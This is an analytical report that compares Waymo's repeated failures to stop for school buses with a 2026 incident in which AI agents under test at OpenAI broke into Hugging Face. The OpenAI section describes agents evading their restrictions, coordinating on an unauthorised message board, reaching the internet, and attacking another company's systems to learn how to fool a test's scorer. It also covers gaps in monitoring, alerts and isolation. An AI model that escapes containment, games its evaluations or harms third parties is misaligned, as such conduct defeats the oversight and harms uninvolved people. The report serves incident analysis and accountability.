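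### What a count of violations leaves out

The district's count can show that a failure has come back, but working out how often Waymo's cars fail also requires the number of times they encountered a stopped school bus.

Waymo's cars illegally passed an average of 1.5 stopped school buses a week in the Austin school district that autumn. If they had met 300 stopped buses a week, they would have failed once in every 200 encounters. If Waymo then tripled its fleet, so that its cars met 900 buses a week, and the number of violations stayed the same, the failure rate would fall to one in 600. If Waymo instead kept its cars away from most bus routes, so that they met only 100 buses a week, violations would fall to one every two weeks even though the software was no better.

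Waymo told a local television station that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States". Calculating the failure rate requires a count of encounters, but this one is vague and covers the whole country, while the best count of violations covers one city. If Waymo published the number of encounters and violations for each city and software version, outsiders could compare the cars' failure rate before and after each update.

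Exposure matters just as much when comparing Waymo with human drivers. Austin's police had cited vehicles more than 7,000 times by January, and Waymo accounted for 24 of the citations, or about 0.3%. Koopman points out that Waymo had only about 200 cars in the city, so it had 12 violations per 100 cars. He estimates roughly one per 100 for human drivers.

But a taxi that works all day will meet more school buses than a private car that is parked most of the day. If each Waymo car met ten times as many as a typical private car, its failure rate per encounter would be only about 1.2 times as high. If it met three times as many, the rate would be four times as high. Nobody has published how many more school buses a Waymo car meets.

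Koopman also concludes that human drivers are "more trainable", because about 98% of those cited in the first half of the school year weren't cited again. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only about 1% of drivers get a citation in half a year, most of those cited wouldn't have received a second one even if they had ignored the first. Waymo can correct every car it owns with one software update, whereas a citation changes the behaviour of one driver at most. That makes about seven months of repeated violations harder to excuse, though the correction may be difficult to develop.

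### The second school year

The public record suggests that Waymo's cars improved, though later than the company had announced. Austin had 14 violations in the 11 weeks before the first assurance and six in the eight weeks after the November update was complete, a period that included holidays. Only one became public over the next ten weeks. Something other than the update may have caused this later drop, such as new software, different routes or better-trained remote agents.

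In November 2026, Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period included the summer holiday, when few school buses run. Austin's new school year began in mid-August, when Aldis (2026) published *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*, so the claim covers about 12 weeks of term. At the previous autumn's rate, Waymo would have had about 18 violations in that time, and chance couldn't plausibly explain a fall to zero. By the 3/n rule, however, the true rate could still be as high as one every four weeks. The district seems to have published no count for the new year, so Waymo's own statement is the only evidence for the claim.

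On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's repair was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall. NHTSA explained that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the repair was complete.

In Austin's public record, 19 of the 26 violations came before that date. NHTSA probably has incidents from other cities or from Waymo's own data that would account for the difference. Atlanta's schools, for example, had recorded nine by January. But "most" also doesn't tell us the rate of violations, because the period after the repair may have been much longer than the period before it, and Waymo's fleet was growing. NHTSA can demand that Waymo provide the number of encounters with school buses, which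 the school district couldn't do.

The query also leaves out Waymo's newer vehicles, which made up more than a third of its fleet of 4,488 at the end of November. If these vehicles use a different driving system, Waymo will have to show separately that they stop for school buses. The NTSB is also still investigating, but it can only make recommendations.

Waymo has been willing to suspend a service when a regulator was involved. In November 2026, it stopped freeway rides in all its markets after two traffic incidents led California's regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). California places more restrictions on driverless cars than Texas does, and in 2023 it suspended the permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise. Austin's school district had better evidence of repeated failures than most regulators get, but it could only ask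 Waymo to suspend service.

On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more recalls of Waymo's entire fleet, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June for driving past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The failures at closed ramps and in closed lanes may have different causes, but they are similar enough that NHTSA should check whether the June repair was too narrow.

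## Missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The model responsible for most of the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had already made a repair on 5 and 6 July, but, as with Waymo's school bus update, it was too narrow, and the unwanted behaviour was back by 8 July.

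OpenAI was only testing these agents and had not deployed them, but they harmed another company. OpenAI had noticed related behaviour three times in the previous seven weeks.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no wider response |
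| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–6 July | An outage, and signs that agents had taken over a shared internal service | Closed the security hole and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Nothing, although the behaviour returned on the 8th and the break-in followed from the 11th | Let the tests run |
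| 19 July | Another security alert | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | A link between that alert and the break-in | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that it was responsible for the break-in, though Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

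The decision of 27 June may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. An agent in a hacking test should act like a hacker, so an alert traced to such a test has an innocent explanation. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed. But the responders had also found agents using the shared service as a message board, when these agents should have been working alone.

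So a team in May and the responders in June had both seen the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered.

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and it admitted weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

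### What the July repair left out

The July repair was reasonable as computer security, but it did not stop agents that could keep trying different approaches. OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' access, closed the hole they had used and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, but about 35 hours later another succeeded because the service had a separate flaw.

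Rebuilding the service also erased the agents' messages, which had worked as a kind of external memory, but it couldn't undo what the main model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when expected tools didn't work, and had sometimes earned a reward for it.

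The circumstances that led to the behaviour hadn't changed either. In May, the first message on the board came from an agent that had no permitted way to finish its task because it couldn't reach a file it needed. In July, the hacking test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

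If somebody had reviewed the May observation and asked why an agent was looking for a way around its restrictions, OpenAI might have learned six weeks earlier that impossible tasks were dangerous. It could then have removed such tasks or rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck. This might not have been enough, because OpenAI trains its models on so many tasks that it struggles to find all the broken ones.

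Even after the break-in, OpenAI at first saw it mainly as a security issue, according to its page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Security staff normally close an intruder's way in because they can't change the intruder. Here the intruder was a model OpenAI had trained, so OpenAI could also change how it behaved.

### Who can stop a test

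OpenAI already had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting and triaging them. In August the company announced changes to that plan, along with new training, monitoring and tests.

| Measure | Status in August | Public evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Severity levels that tell staff which behaviour to escalate | Promised | OpenAI seems to have published none |
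| Decision rights: who can stop a run, isolate systems or approve a restart | Promised | OpenAI seems to have published none |
| A pause after 30 minutes unless staff can show that a severe alert is false | In force, according to OpenAI | Outsiders cannot check |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | In development | None |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Required for capable models that use tools in training or tests | Extended by November to all internal uses involving tools, according to OpenAI |
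| Training models to stop safely and distrust other agents' instructions | Partly under way | Good results for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own test, mixed ones in the AI Security Institute's |
| A new test of whether models attack systems outside their task | Done | OpenAI published early results; outsiders cannot repeat the test |
| Stricter isolation of research systems | Partly done | Outsiders cannot check |

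On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

It is less clear whether the rule would have stopped the test in June. OpenAI describes the rule as part of the system that monitors models' written reasoning, but the June alert came from a network security tool. Responders had also found an explanation for that alert. Whether the same event would now count as severe depends on severity levels that OpenAI was still working out in August.

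Agents can also do a lot in half an hour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents in the first three hours of July's main message board, an average of about 200 every half hour. But the break-in began more than two days after those agents started talking, so a pause of this kind could still have prevented it.

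OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is an easy test, because the company had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. The monitors may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

False alarms could weaken the rule. Suppose OpenAI runs 1,000 tests a week, one of them goes badly wrong, and the monitor flags that one and 2% of the others. Staff would receive about 20 false alarms for every real one, and after a few months they might dismiss alerts too quickly. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down a test automatically. This would prevent staff from dismissing those alerts, but it would also stop many harmless tests.

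Isolation is a stronger safeguard than any alert because it works even if nobody is paying attention. It was the safeguard that failed in July, and OpenAI is adding independent layers of it so that one flaw no longer opens a path to the internet. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in a publication of 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

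In OpenAI's new test, using ChatGPT's system prompt and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but less so for research tests, which ran with lighter instructions. The prompt and software also don't remove the tendency from the models' weights.

The plan is also vague about who is responsible. OpenAI promised to specify which teams must respond to an incident, whereas guidance for American hospitals recommends naming one person responsible for each action. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that soon after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed its models' risks and developed ways to reduce them. Other groups may have taken over that work. OpenAI says an internal advisory group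 and a committee of its board oversee the repairs.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders study the incident at its offices for a total of six days. The three were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

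Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's technical report instead presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test's answers online. The difference matters for the repair, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

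The investigators didn't take payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. No human could read so much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it summarised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

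A more serious limit is that OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out the company's safeguards, response and planned repairs. They also left out how the behaviour arose in training. The only detailed account of the missed warnings is therefore OpenAI's own, and in August the company was still reviewing how it had handled them. In the Waymo case, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board published the question a remote worker received and the worker's wrong answer. No outsider seems to have published anything comparable about the decision of 27 June.

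OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and they acknowledged that this had influenced some drafting and editing choices, but they stood by their findings.

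A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers could run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away.

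Even so, the investigation set a useful precedent. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in their data, and it gave them far more of the models' reasoning than it published.

### Criticism of the report and California's lawsuit

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's technical report omitted the exact instructions the agents had received and was less technical than Hugging Face's own account. Wijk and colleagues reported some of the missing instructions. The agents were allowed only one method of solving each task and were told they would fail if they used another. They put much of their effort into getting around this rule, which is further evidence that an instruction is a weak action.

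Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's blog post does quote the models at length. The omission of the employees' reasoning matters more for learning from the incident, because the right fix depends on what they were thinking. Better training for on-call staff would help if they misread the alert, but not if they understood it and thought they lacked the authority to stop an expensive test.

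A court case might reveal more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it.

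Some evidence supports that reply. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But if every company has this problem, OpenAI should have expected it, so the evidence helps Bonta's case as much as OpenAI's.

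Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In an earlier suit, a public interest law nonprofit went further, arguing that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). According to OpenAI's own timeline, some employees knew that agents were evading their restrictions, but that doesn't show that anyone expected an attack on another company. A court will face the same risk of hindsight bias as a hospital review.

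The lawsuit could help others learn from the incident if it forces OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the decision of 27 June. It could also make developers less frank, because OpenAI's opponents can now quote its admission that early signals "should have" led to an earlier response. American law protects surgeons from having such admissions quoted against them when they discuss a complication at a conference.

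### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

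Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that both sides gave fuller accounts on 9 October. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and wrote that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work required a high degree of trust, but gave no details of what the three had done.

Korbak wrote that he was told he had been fired for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its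 promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have broken a rule about how to share information while doing a job that required him to share it. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons for such rules, since records of a break-in could help another attacker. Unless OpenAI discloses which rule the researchers broke, outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable or whether the company applied it fairly.

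The effect on the remaining staff may depend more on what they expect to happen to them than on who is right, as with junior doctors at a hospital conference. An employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs over dealings with outsiders can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to share less. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

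OpenAI attributes the failure of the May observation to reach the right people to weak escalation, and nothing published so far suggests that fear was a cause. But OpenAI's new plan still relies partly on employees to report misbehaviour that the monitors miss, so it would work less well if employees became reluctant to speak up.

There is no good public evidence on whether this has happened. The researchers know the company well, but they and OpenAI are both parties to the dispute. A fall in internal reports would be as hard to interpret as it is in hospitals. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's research staff, run by someone outside the company, would be more informative. OpenAI could also publish its rules on what employees may tell an outside evaluator, without revealing anything about the three people it dismissed.
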